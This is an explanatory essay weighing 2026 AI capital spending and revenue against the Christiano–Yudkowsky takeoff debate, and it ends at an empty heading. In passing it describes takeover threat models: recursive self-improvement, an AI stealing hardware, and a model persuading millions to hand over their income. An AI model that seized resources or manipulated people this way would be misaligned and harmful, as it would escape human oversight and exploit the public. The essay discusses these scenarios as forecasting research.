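# How fast-takeoff proponents reconcile the AI investment boom with a sharp capability jump

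## What fast and slow takeoff mean, and how large the AI buildout is

Takeoff is the transition from AI about as capable as people to AI far more capable than all of them. Writers on the future of AI have disagreed since at least 2008 about how abrupt it will be. Those who expect a fast takeoff think the transition will be abrupt and that earlier AI will change the world little by comparison. Those who expect a slow takeoff think weaker AI will transform the economy first, so powerful AI will continue a trend people can already see.

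For years, fast-takeoff and slow-takeoff writers had little evidence beyond analogies. Since about 2023, companies have spent very large sums on chips, data centres, power and AI research. This buildout looks a lot like the run-up that slow-takeoff writers predicted, and much less like the setting of older fast-takeoff scenarios. How strongly that supports the slow-takeoff view depends on what each side meant by its terms and on how large the spending is.

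### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

The dispute took its familiar form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it at length on a blog. Yudkowsky then pictured a few programmers with modest computing power finding the right ideas. Their program would become good enough at AI research to improve itself, and the improved version would be better at improving itself again, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The system could then pull far ahead of every other system before most people had heard of it. In this scenario, progress is limited by insight, and a large budget hardly matters.

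According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post whose author followed the debate at the time, Yudkowsky thought the whole process might take anywhere from a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts the clock. Hanson expected something closer to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. Many people in many places would invent and improve many technologies over decades, each advance giving others something to build on. The world would end up very different, but nobody could point to the day it changed. Hanson also expected the first human-level AIs to be copies of human brains running on computers. That prediction now looks wrong, since machine learning has moved much faster than brain copying, but his argument that many contributors would drive the change does not depend on it.

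Slow and fast takeoff call for different preparations. If takeoff is slow, people can test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones, and governments have time to notice what is happening. A fast takeoff, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, might begin while conventional wisdom still puts transformative AI thirty years away. Researchers would need a theory of how to make the system safe beforehand, without trial and error. One small advantage is that a single group would control the process and would not have to steer it through the usual politics.

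### Christiano's definitions and the output-doubling test

Ten years after that debate, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, took up the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined fast takeoff as a breakthrough within a small group, and slow takeoff as a continuous acceleration spread over the broader economy "or a large firm". By this definition, a takeoff is slow if one rich company's AI improves steadily and ever more quickly, even though the progress is concentrated in a few hands.

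The definitions of fast and slow takeoff link how many people are involved to how smoothly capability rises, but the two can vary independently. A sudden leap inside a company with thousands of staff and tens of billions of dollars fits neither definition well. It would still be a sharp jump, meaning a rise in capability much larger than the earlier trend would produce over the same time.

Christiano thought the real disagreement was about the period before very powerful AI exists. He reasoned that someone will build a slightly worse version of a powerful system first, and that this version will already transform the world. He therefore planned for a world in upheaval. His opponents, as he understood them, were planning for a world much like 2018, except that one group was about to gain a decisive advantage.

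He proposed a way to measure the difference, which can be called the output-doubling test. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling starts. Without this requirement, a fast takeoff could also pass the test, because any year in which output doubles falls within a four-year stretch in which output at least doubles, barring a slump. He also expected an eight-year doubling to come before a two-year doubling.

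World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten, which is growth of a little under 3% a year. Doubling in eight years would require growth of about 9% a year, doubling in four about 19%, and doubling in one 100%. Even the first stage of a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

The name "slow takeoff" is misleading, since Christiano warned that even a slow one would give governments only a few years to react. He expected AI that could support growth of, say, 50% a year to arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI that could support 100%. The top of Yudkowsky's range was also a few years, so the two forecasts can overlap in duration. They differ on how much effect weaker AI will already have had on the world when the strongest kind arrives. Christiano himself put the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three,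 according to Astral Codex Ten.

The test is an imperfect measure of what AI can do, because output may lag behind capability. Yudkowsky gave the example of self-driving cars, which regulators could keep off the roads for longer than AI takes to go from useful to catastrophic. The test also gives no result if output never doubles within a year, whether because AI disappoints or because it kills everyone first.

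Whether progress looks smooth also depends on which quantity is measured. Astral Codex Ten imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, the result is a paper in a minor journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The AI's IQ grows at a constant rate throughout, but there is an enormous jump by any measure most people care about.

### Capital spending

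People who cite the AI boom in this argument often conflate three quantities. Capital spending is what companies spend on long-lasting buildings and equipment, and it reflects what they expect to sell later. Revenue is what customers pay now. The effect on total output is how much more the economy produces because AI exists, and it is the only one used in the output-doubling test. At present, capital spending is very large, revenue is growing extremely fast from a small base, and the effect on total output is hard to detect in economy-wide figures.

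The largest spenders are Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Microsoft. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, compiled the companies' forecasts after their October earnings reports and found a total of $720–740 billion for 2026. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, which was 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. The table gives the figures in billions of dollars, with Microsoft's third quarter taken from Chittum (2026), *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*.

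| Company | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October | Spent in the third quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (an estimate) | 170 | 45.2 |

The companies have not yet given figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. In July, analysts' estimates averaged nearly $950 billion, Fortune (2026) reported.

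Some of this spending is not on AI. Amazon, for example, spent $51.1 billion of its $78.7 billion on its cloud division, which also runs a great deal of ordinary software. But AI accounts for most of the increase, which is now straining even these companies' finances. Their combined free cash flow (the cash left after operating costs and capital projects) was about $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70% from a year before. It was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the latest quarter.

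Executives defend the spending by pointing to customer demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, said in October that demand still exceeded supply, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, forecast cloud growth above 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Fitzgerald, who counts mentions of superintelligence on these earnings calls, found none for Amazon or Alphabet. Those two companies, at least, are justifying the buildout to investors by pointing to sales of computing power, without appealing to a coming jump in capability.

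The companies that train the leading models have also committed to future spending. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. This spending is spread over many years. When Anthropic updated the total to $900.9 billion, it expected to incur about half by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, with only $70.7 billion due in the twelve months from September 2026. Adding these commitments to the capital spending above would count some data centres twice, because an AI company that rents computing power from a cloud provider is paying for data centres the provider has built.

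### Revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic are the obvious companies to look at for revenue, since AI is nearly all they sell. Both often quote annualised revenue, or run rate, which projects sales from a recent period over a full year. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) put their combined run rate at $100 billion by July. Press reports from the time roughly agree. Anthropic passed $65 billion in July, according to the Reuters story carried as KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, and OpenAI was above $40 billion by mid-August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026).

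The total has since risen to about $131 billion, with most of the increase coming from Anthropic. Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

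Booked revenue is lower, as expected when sales are climbing. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. At that rate, the two companies together would take in $108 billion a year.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue figures are not directly comparable because the companies count sales through partners differently (Mills 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Under Anthropic's method, OpenAI's September figure would have been close to $70 billion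 instead of $50 billion. This difference matters much less to the takeoff argument, which compares AI revenue with the whole economy, than it does to investors.

### Share of output

The American economy produces a little over $30 trillion a year, so $131 billion is about 0.4% of it. If OpenAI's sales were counted the way Anthropic counts its own, the share would be closer to 0.5%. World output, roughly $120 trillion, is a fairer comparison because these companies have customers everywhere, and the share of that is about 0.1%. These shares exclude AI products from Google, Microsoft and others, so total AI revenue is higher.

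Revenue can understate AI's effect on output, because a programmer who pays $20 a month for a tool may get far more than $20 of extra work done. It can also overstate the effect, because some spending on AI replaces spending on other software. Neither correction could make up the shortfall from Christiano's test. Growth of 19% a year would add more than $20 trillion to world output in the first year alone, over a hundred times what OpenAI and Anthropic now sell. Growth that fast has not happened, so the test is still unresolved.

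The sums are far larger than people were used to a few years ago, though. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed at annual spending of about $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. Research budgets differ from capital spending, and no 2026 figure is directly comparable to his. But Anthropic alone had $17.5 billion of operating expenses in the third quarter. That includes the cost of serving customers, but it is still well above Christiano's guess for a whole year of AI research. The four technology companies' capital spending for 2026 is more than six times his two guesses combined.

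Slow-takeoff writers expected AI to become a huge, heavily funded industry before it became overwhelmingly powerful. The industry is now huge measured by spending, but not yet by economic output. The question is whether the spending is evidence against a sharp jump.

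## Why slow-takeoff writers expected heavy investment and count it in their favour

Slow-takeoff writers see heavy investment as both a sign and a cause of gradual progress. Christiano reasoned that a slightly worse AI will come before an extremely capable one and will already be worth a great deal. If so, investors will fund it early. Their money brings in researchers, who try the easy and obvious improvements first. By the time AI is close to superhuman, few of those improvements remain, and each new system is only a little better than the last.

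Each step of the argument depends on the one before. If the slightly worse AI is nearly useless, nobody has a reason to pay for it, and only a handful of people may be working in the field when the important discovery comes. The buildout is direct evidence that investors pay early, but much weaker evidence that large surprises then become rare.

### The $X/2 argument

In his 2018 essay, Christiano argued that if a company could raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising $X/2 six months earlier to train one that could "merely radically transform the world". The owner of the earlier AI would collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, he argued, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a large military advantage and used it to seize what the latecomer had.

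If X is $100 billion, someone should have spent $50 billion six months before. Christiano took only this one step, but repeating the reasoning, as long as the weaker systems would pay for themselves, gives $25 billion one year before and about $1.6 billion three years before. Spending on the largest project would then roughly quadruple each year, and a newcomer with the full $100 billion would find that others had already invested in the opportunity.

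The argument assumes that spending half the money six months earlier buys something nearly as useful. Yudkowsky attacked that assumption in September 2021, in an online chat with Christiano about the essay. He agreed that the conclusion follows if there are no abrupt steps in the technology, in the AI's thinking ability or in what that ability lets it do, but they disagreed about whether there are such steps. If an AI's improvements to itself start to compound only above some threshold, a system just below the threshold may have a small fraction of the effect of one just above it. Yudkowsky granted that a company might get rich from, say, a superhuman translator six months before the end, but he didn't think this would make the next system arrive any less suddenly.

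Yudkowsky also doubted that investors see so far ahead. When he and Christiano continued their discussion the following week, joined by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, markets were falling over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company. Yudkowsky had read about Evergrande several weeks earlier. He asked why investment in AI should arrive early and smoothly if even heavily traded markets react that late.

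Events have favoured Christiano on this point. The four largest technology companies' capital spending for 2026 is more than five times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors and executives are willing to fund AI well before most of the sales arrive.

### What Christiano forecast in 2021

In 2021, Christiano estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and told Yudkowsky he was betting on "something more like trillions". He expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He also expected chip manufacturing to expand enormously and buyers to bid up the price of everything it needed. Much of the money would come from investors hoping for future profits, though he thought revenues would probably be in the trillions as well. In their exchange, this expected investment was his main reason for doubting that a newcomer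 could leap ahead, because the newcomer would face "an industry that has invested trillions in cumulative R&D".

A week later he estimated that building transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion in total, including chips, software and data centres. He considered an estimate of $100 billion for a single model only slightly high. He expected the hardware and software industries behind AI to account for 10–20% of economic output by the time AI took over the work of improving AI.

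Christiano also told Yudkowsky and Cotra that low growth in AI would be significant evidence for Yudkowsky's view, and that fast takeoff would become significantly more likely the further the true cost fell below $10 trillion. By his own account, spending that stalled at its 2021 level would have counted against him, so slow-takeoff writers can fairly count the boom partly in their favour.

So far Christiano's forecast has been right about the direction, but growth has reached only part of the size he predicted. The four companies' capital spending from 2024 to 2026 is well over $1 trillion, more than a tenth of the $10 trillion he forecast, although not all of it is for AI. But this year's spending is about 0.6% of world output, and AI revenue is still far from trillions. In 2023 he roughly calculated how far growing AI revenue should shift opinion, but he made the forecast before most of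 that growth.

### Why a crowded field should have fewer surprises

Money could make progress smoother in several ways, most simply by funding researchers who use up the easy gains. Yudkowsky described an AI system that works only after its builders learn about a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he didn't expect it at the state of the art, where people have already tried the known techniques.

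Each contribution also matters less when many people are contributing. Christiano thought this was already true of deep learning by 2021, and that new designs increasingly helped about as much as a modest increase in model size. He estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, needed about a third as much computing power as a well-tuned version of the older design it replaced. Yudkowsky was sceptical of that figure. If the estimate is right, even one of the field's best-known inventions helped no more than a moderately larger budget would have.

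A field that already spends nearly all it can has little room for a sudden increase in spending. A company can't spend a hundred times more on a problem than anyone has before if its competitors are already spending billions on it.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth far more than $X, but that a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen because it had worked well. He expected most new inventions to start crude and to become important only after an industry had grown up around them. The Wright brothers' aeroplane, for example, needed a lot of improvement before it mattered much.

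He acknowledged that nuclear weapons are the hardest case for him. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country responsible for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions, so it was nothing like the work of a small team. But the example also counts against the crowded-field argument, because governments were already spending vast sums on weapons and one project still produced a completely different kind of weapon.

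### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky saw the win as a clear break in trend, and Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating its size.

According to Christiano and colleagues, Go programs improved by about one stone (a fixed difference in playing strength) a year from 1980 to 2015. The first AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, which is close to the old rate, and greater computing power during play explained about one of those stones. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, departed further from the trend by gaining roughly eight more stones. Christiano first estimated that this put DeepMind five or six years ahead of the earlier trend.

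Yudkowsky worried that someone had chosen stones with hindsight because they made the result look predictable. He preferred Elo, the usual rating system, which measures strength by the results of games. Christiano redid the calculation:

- AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best system of 2012.
- The earlier rate of progress was about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress.
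- About five years had passed, which left DeepMind 11 years ahead of schedule.
- Extra hardware during play accounted for at least two of those years, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences at the top.

He first reduced the estimate to seven to nine years, then settled on about ten, "which I agree is just a lot bigger than 5". Both men ended up accepting that there had been a large break in the trend over time, but they still disagreed about its cause.

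Christiano's explanation was money and staff. Very few people had worked seriously on Go, and a single programmer had written most of Zen, one of the leading earlier programs. Then a large laboratory took up the problem. Christiano expected the curve to look reasonable if playing strength were plotted against research spending instead of time. This was closer to a prediction than a finding, since he admitted he did not know the history in much detail.

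Yudkowsky replied that AlphaGo contained little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He also thought Christiano was defining the field too conveniently. Companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's computing power was trying to build a system like it. Christiano answered that general spending on software didn't show how crowded Go was. Both descriptions of the field are reasonable, which is a problem for the crowded-field argument because its supporters can explain a jump after the fact by defining the field so narrowly that hardly anybody was in it.

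Forecasters had given AlphaGo about a 20% chance of beating Lee, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed. Christiano thought an earlier paper on neural networks for Go had made the result easy to predict, though this may be hindsight. When Yudkowsky asked whether he had predicted it at the time, Christiano proposed searching his old comments, and the discussion moved on.

AlphaGo can't settle the matter, because the extra money and the new combination of ideas came at the same time. A better test would be an equally large jump in a field where many people were already working. Yudkowsky suggested AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which had shocked specialists. Christiano did not know how many people had been working on the problem, so he could not say whether AlphaFold 2 was a counterexample.

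### Christiano's exception for very fast growth

Christiano accepted that if a sudden rise in spending caused the jump in Go, another could cause a jump in AI generally. He told Yudkowsky that his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if people jumped "from $100B of R&D ever to $1T in a single year". The $100 billion is the field's total spending to date, so one year's research would cost ten times as much as all previous research.

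Present growth is nowhere near that. Suppose spending grows by a fraction *g* every year and reaches *S* this year. All earlier spending then adds up to

*S*/(1 + *g*) + *S*/(1 + *g*)² + … = *S*/*g*,

so this year's spending is *g* times everything that came before. Christiano's exception has *g* equal to 10. At the 84% annual growth in the four technology companies' latest quarterly capital spending, *g* is 0.84, less than a tenth as much. The annual totals lead to the same conclusion without assuming steady growth. Spending in 2026 is about three times that of 2024 alone, so it can't be close to ten times the sum of all earlier years.

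Capital spending is an imperfect proxy for research spending, since many of the new machines will serve customers. Parts of the industry can also grow much faster than the whole. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for instance, rose twelvefold in a year. Christiano's second version of the exception is harder to rule out, because a sharp rise in spending on one neglected kind of research might not show up in industry totals. He told Yudkowsky and Cotra that progress could be faster still if AI self-improvement were like Go, with a few individuals working on it until Google spent $10 billion over a few years.

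The industry as a whole, though, has less and less room for such a jump. A tenfold increase from this year's $730 billion or so would be $7.3 trillion a year, about 6% of world output, and the present level already strains the largest companies' finances. The buildout supports slow takeoff most directly by making it much harder to repeat the move from lone programmers to a large laboratory, which by Christiano's account produced AlphaGo's lead.

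### Whether the argument assumes smoothness

Yudkowsky's broadest objection was that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default without justifying it. He thought Christiano's essay went through the arguments for a jump, pointed out a possible weakness in each and returned to smooth progress. He imagined someone writing the opposite essay, taking fast takeoff as the default and dismissing the arguments for slow takeoff in the same way.

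He uses examples to dispute the first step of the investment argument, that a slightly worse AI is nearly as valuable. He knew of no earlier company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, and no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An almost-critical nuclear reactor did exist an hour before the first critical one, but it was no use as a slightly weaker reactor.

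Christiano replied that he based his default view on history. He expected AI to develop like computers, semiconductors, cars, trains, solar panels and most other technologies, and he asked for counterexamples other than nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives him some support. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrive at once, much as Christiano did for AlphaGo, and finds no convincing reason to think a large jump is more likely in AI than the "extremely low base rate for all technologies" suggests. AI Impacts still considers the question open. A low base rate is a good reason to start out sceptical of jumps, but it is weaker evidence against jumps in usefulness, which can change abruptly while a technical measure rises steadily.

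Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the evolution of humans, whose abilities went far beyond those of other apes after a fairly small biological change. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department, so its sales jump when it finally does. A company that cared about profit would have set one up sooner. Similarly, the more money people spend looking for easy gains in AI, the fewer should be left.

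Yudkowsky thought this explained too little. He argued that the jump may have taken the form it did because evolution did not select for scientific ability, but it still happened, so small changes to a mind can sometimes produce very broad abilities. In a later discussion among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger made the related point that whether an undiscovered algorithm can reason like a scientist without enormous computing power is a fact about the physical world. He did not see why the modest record of past innovations should bear on it.

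A crowded field can affect when people find such an algorithm and how well it works at first, though not whether it exists. With thousands of well-funded researchers searching, someone is more likely to find it early, while it is still slow and clumsy, and others can then improve it in stages. This requires some of them to be searching in the right place, and Yudkowsky thought important technologies often came from places investors had overlooked.

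## What fast-takeoff writers said about investment before the boom

Fast-takeoff writers often answer the argument that the AI buildout counts against their view by denying that they ever predicted low investment. Readers can check this against their main texts, which are public and dated. In making the denial, these writers conflate two predictions, one about investment and one about economic effects. A writer can expect companies to invest heavily in AI and still expect the wider economy to look ordinary until just before takeoff. Yudkowsky said far more about the economy than about investment, and he based most of his views on investment on his views on the economy.

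### The brain in a basement

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008 and then live in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, according to LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The best-known line about small teams comes from the live debate, where Yudkowsky told the audience that he and his colleagues tended to picture "a brain in a box in a basement". This was his 2008 scenario of a few programmers and a self-improving program, but he added that the team would combine its own insights with published work.

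In 2022, Christiano cited this passage (page 436 of the published debate) when he questioned Yudkowsky's judgement about how scientific fields work. He took it to mean that Yudkowsky expected real AI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

That is a fair reading, but the passage is about who builds the AI and leaves out what everybody else spends. A large industry could be spending billions on other designs while the team in the basement works. Still, in Yudkowsky's picture, money would contribute little. He guessed that the field needed about ten more major insights into intelligence, and he thought one or two advances in a mind's basic design might be enough for it to outcompete the world. Hanson thought a mind needed a vast stock of knowledge and skills that no small group could assemble alone.

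In the 2008 posts, which Kaj Sotala summarised for the same volume, Yudkowsky came closer to explaining how the size of an industry matters. Hanson had brought up Douglas Engelbart, who set out in 1962 to build computer tools for improving human thought. Engelbart's team worked on its own tools but never pulled far ahead of anyone. Yudkowsky replied that a team responsible for only 1% of the progress it uses gains very little from improving itself, since a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. By this argument, nobody is likely to get far ahead as long as progress needs thousands or millions of engineers and an AI can't do their work.

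By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, then, a large industry holds back a sudden local jump until AI can replace the people in it. He also described a less likely path in which researchers push an AI fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He supposed that such a system might already be using huge amounts of hardware, so it couldn't leap ahead just by adding more. Today's leading AI companies look more like this path than the basement scenario. Even on this path, he expected an intelligence explosion once the AI understood how it itself worked.

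In 2008, Hanson expected "enormous investment" in copies of human brains, but only after news got out that someone had made a working copy, even a very expensive one. Neither man forecast the present boom, in which an industry spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year before anyone agrees that human-level AI has arrived.

### Yudkowsky's 2013 paper

Two years after the live debate, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) described what would make a takeoff local or global. In the extreme local case, a few leading projects keep their research secret, and one of them finds a basic algorithmic improvement that the others lack. In the extreme global case, many projects trade improvements, and each AI gets most of its progress from the others. Yudkowsky does not include a level of spending among the conditions for either case.

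Yudkowsky leaned towards the local case, mainly because he expected an AI to get large returns from improving itself, but he was less sure than in 2008. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared code, and this, together with Hanson's arguments, had moved him "significantly" towards taking the global case seriously.

In his sketch of the explosion itself, the AI quickly becomes more intelligent by rewriting its software, or by buying or stealing "orders of magnitude more hardware". Getting more hardware works best for a system that starts out using a small part of the computing power already available. Unlike rewriting software, it is much harder for a system that already fills some of the world's largest data centres, because nobody has a hundred times as much hardware ready to rent out.

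Yudkowsky's denial holds for what he wrote from 2008 to 2013, if he is denying only that he forecast low investment. But the project he treated as typical was small and cheap, and the leading projects are now large and expensive. OpenAI credited almost 300 people for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic now spends billions of dollars every quarter. A basement team could still overtake them, since nobody has yet built the system Yudkowsky was describing, but this has become harder to believe. Christiano has written that the debate has moved from whether nine people could take over the world with AI to whether a $10 trillion company could explosively grow to $300 trillion, which he considers a completely different dispute.

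### Bostrom on large and small projects

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more careful about project size in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought the idea of an intelligence explosion to a wide audience. He thought large, well-funded projects would probably be the ones to copy human brains, because the work would require many kinds of expertise and a lot of equipment. Depending on its design, AI might need a very large research programme or only a small group, and he wouldn't rule out a lone hacker. He thought an AI with many parts that people must tune to work together would probably need a large project, while one person might be able to build a simple AI that depends on a few correct principles.

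Bostrom also gave investment a role in the takeoff itself. He wrote the speed of an AI's improvement as a ratio:

*rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance*

Recalcitrance is how hard an AI system is to improve. Optimisation power is the skilled effort going into improving it, which comes from the AI itself, the project that built it and the rest of the world. Bostrom expected the human part of this effort to grow once an approach looked promising, because projects would hire more researchers and buy more computing power.

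On Bostrom's account, heavy spending makes a takeoff faster. In one of his illustrations, steady outside effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. Growth is proportional to effort, so twice the outside effort would double capability every nine months. Slow-takeoff writers argue that early spending also uses up the easy improvements, which in Bostrom's terms raises recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further.

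Bostrom's timing differs from what happened, though. He was mostly describing a rise in effort after the system reached the human level, which he treated as the start of takeoff. He thought the rise would be especially dramatic if human-level AI surprised the world and a small project suddenly became the focus of intense research everywhere. He allowed that investors might notice earlier, but he didn't describe a decade in which the largest companies put much of their cash into systems that were still clearly worse than people at many jobs.

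Bostrom also noted that an expensive project would be harder to scale up. An AI that ran on a personal computer could get thousands of times more computing power for a million dollars, whereas scaling up a program that already ran on a supercomputer would cost far more. He thought a fast takeoff (hours to weeks) or a medium one was more likely than a slow one. But he said he couldn't rule out a slow takeoff, partly because the first human-level AI might come from a large project whose machines would be expensive to multiply.

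Bostrom never predicted that investment would stay low, and he explicitly allowed for a very large project. But anyone who accepted his reasoning in 2014 should count the buildout as some evidence for a slower takeoff, because it makes the cheap thousandfold expansion less likely.

### "Pretty darn prohibited"

Yudkowsky's clearest statement on investment, from September 2021, is also the hardest to reconcile with the denial. Christiano had forecast trillions in investment and probably trillions in revenue. Yudkowsky answered that "this all" sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, and he asked for an earlier prediction they could bet on.

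It isn't clear how much "this all" covers. Christiano's forecast had several parts, and Yudkowsky could have found the whole impossible without objecting to every part. Earlier that day, Yudkowsky had commented on a passage in which Christiano said he expected people to see powerful AI coming and to invest heavily. Yudkowsky's reply did not address investment. He said that he had never expected such AI to be an accidental by-product, and that he expected it to come from a deliberate research project whose prototype would be well ahead of anything on sale.

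What he said next suggests that he did doubt the investment, however. He told Christiano that the main way to get rapidly increasing investment was for AI to make huge profits that bureaucracies couldn't effectively prohibit. He thought such profits would be rare, for several reasons:

- Designing a vaccine took about a day, but getting permission to sell it took years, so an AI that designed vaccines faster would change little.
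- Regulation accounted for most of the cost of aeroplanes and medical technology, and building more houses was often illegal however cheap AI made it.
- A slightly better product would not get past these barriers. A digital currency 10% better than e-gold, an early system that the authorities had shut down, would also have been illegal. Bitcoin attracted enormous spending on electricity and chips because it held out against regulators for long enough.

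Yudkowsky could imagine AI doing what Bitcoin did, though he said he didn't mainly expect it. In his example, a copy of a future GPT-5 would persuade hundreds of millions of people to hand over much of their income, and the trillions in profit would attract a matching amount of investment.

Christiano replied by listing things AI could help make, including factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might block them all but doubted that the whole world would. He also thought AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars a year in revenue just by drawing on what companies already spent on technology research. When Christiano asked whether he denied that investment was already rising rapidly, or only doubted that it would pass some high threshold, Yudkowsky went back to his account of profits and regulators and never named a level of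 investment that would prove him wrong.

### How Yudkowsky's reasoning about profits has fared

Yudkowsky was partly right about where AI could make money. He said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as AI companions or Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant. Christiano guessed that Codex might earn less than $10 million a year at first and then double annually, which would put it at no more than about $160 million by 2025. By the end of that year, Anthropic said its own coding assistant, also a lightly regulated product, had passed $1 billion in annualised revenue.

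He was wrong to expect regulation to keep investment down. The market for business software was large enough to justify some of the spending, and investors were willing to fund the rest before the profits arrived. Most of the buildout wouldn't have happened yet if AI investment had depended on existing profits.

Trillions in annual revenue also sounded prohibited to him, and they haven't appeared. So far, the boom has contradicted what he said about investment much more clearly than what he said about revenue.

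### What Yudkowsky allowed the same night

Less than an hour after the "prohibited" remark, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI were "a pretty big deal" in ten years but nothing much like a general intelligence had arrived. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. He suggested that by then people might have self-driving cars and a far better Codex, and AI companions might be the subject of a moral panic and "a hundred-billion-dollar industry".

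That figure covers only the companions, not AI as a whole, so he was allowing for a total AI industry of more than $100 billion by 2031. The revenues of 2026 are within what he considered possible, though the main product is different.

Shortly after midnight he allowed for much more investment. He wrote that there could be "a trillion bucks in what looks like AI R&D" while the system that ended the world was a strange prototype off to one side. He compared it to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which accounted for a tiny part of all spending on travel. He argued that Christiano's argument would fail even with that much research spending, though little more than an hour earlier he had called trillions in investment and revenue nearly impossible.

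The two statements are compatible. He thought a huge industry was unlikely, but its appearance would not have changed his view that a sudden jump could happen. Since he wrote this before the boom, nobody can fairly call it an excuse he invented afterwards. The boom still counts somewhat against him because he thought it was unlikely, even though he had said his main conclusion would survive it.

The following afternoon he was more specific about how investment and a sharp jump might fit together. He thought powerful AI could first come from extending an approach that had already made some investors rich, with dozens of competitors now pursuing the same goal. He found it "a bit less" imaginable that it would come from exactly the direction the crowd was taking. In his reading of history, someone usually had to depart a little from the popular forecast. So he considered it possible that the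 heavily funded companies were taking the right approach, as those companies now believe, but he thought this was one of the less likely outcomes.

### Predictions about economic growth

Yudkowsky was much firmer about economic output. He told Christiano that he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died. Christiano's essay had described fast takeoff as growth leaping from 3% a year to 3,000%, and Yudkowsky objected that he had never expected a period of 3,000% growth. He thought world output tends to return to its trend after a disturbance, and that only an AI powerful enough to ignore human institutions could move it off that trend permanently.

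Christiano and Yudkowsky came close to betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely, but Yudkowsky found it hard to imagine. Yudkowsky said it was not strictly impossible under his model, and that if AI clearly caused such growth, he would agree that it looked like the start of what Christiano had forecast.

AI's effect on growth is still hard to see in economy-wide figures, as Yudkowsky expected. He deserves only a little credit for this so far, because Christiano gave no date for the year of 10% growth and it could still come. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected both low investment and little economic effect. These predictions should be judged separately, because investment has been enormous while the economic effect is still small.

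The denial is only partly true of Yudkowsky in 2021. He never made low investment a requirement for a sudden jump, but he did state an expectation about investment, and it was wrong.

### Later concessions

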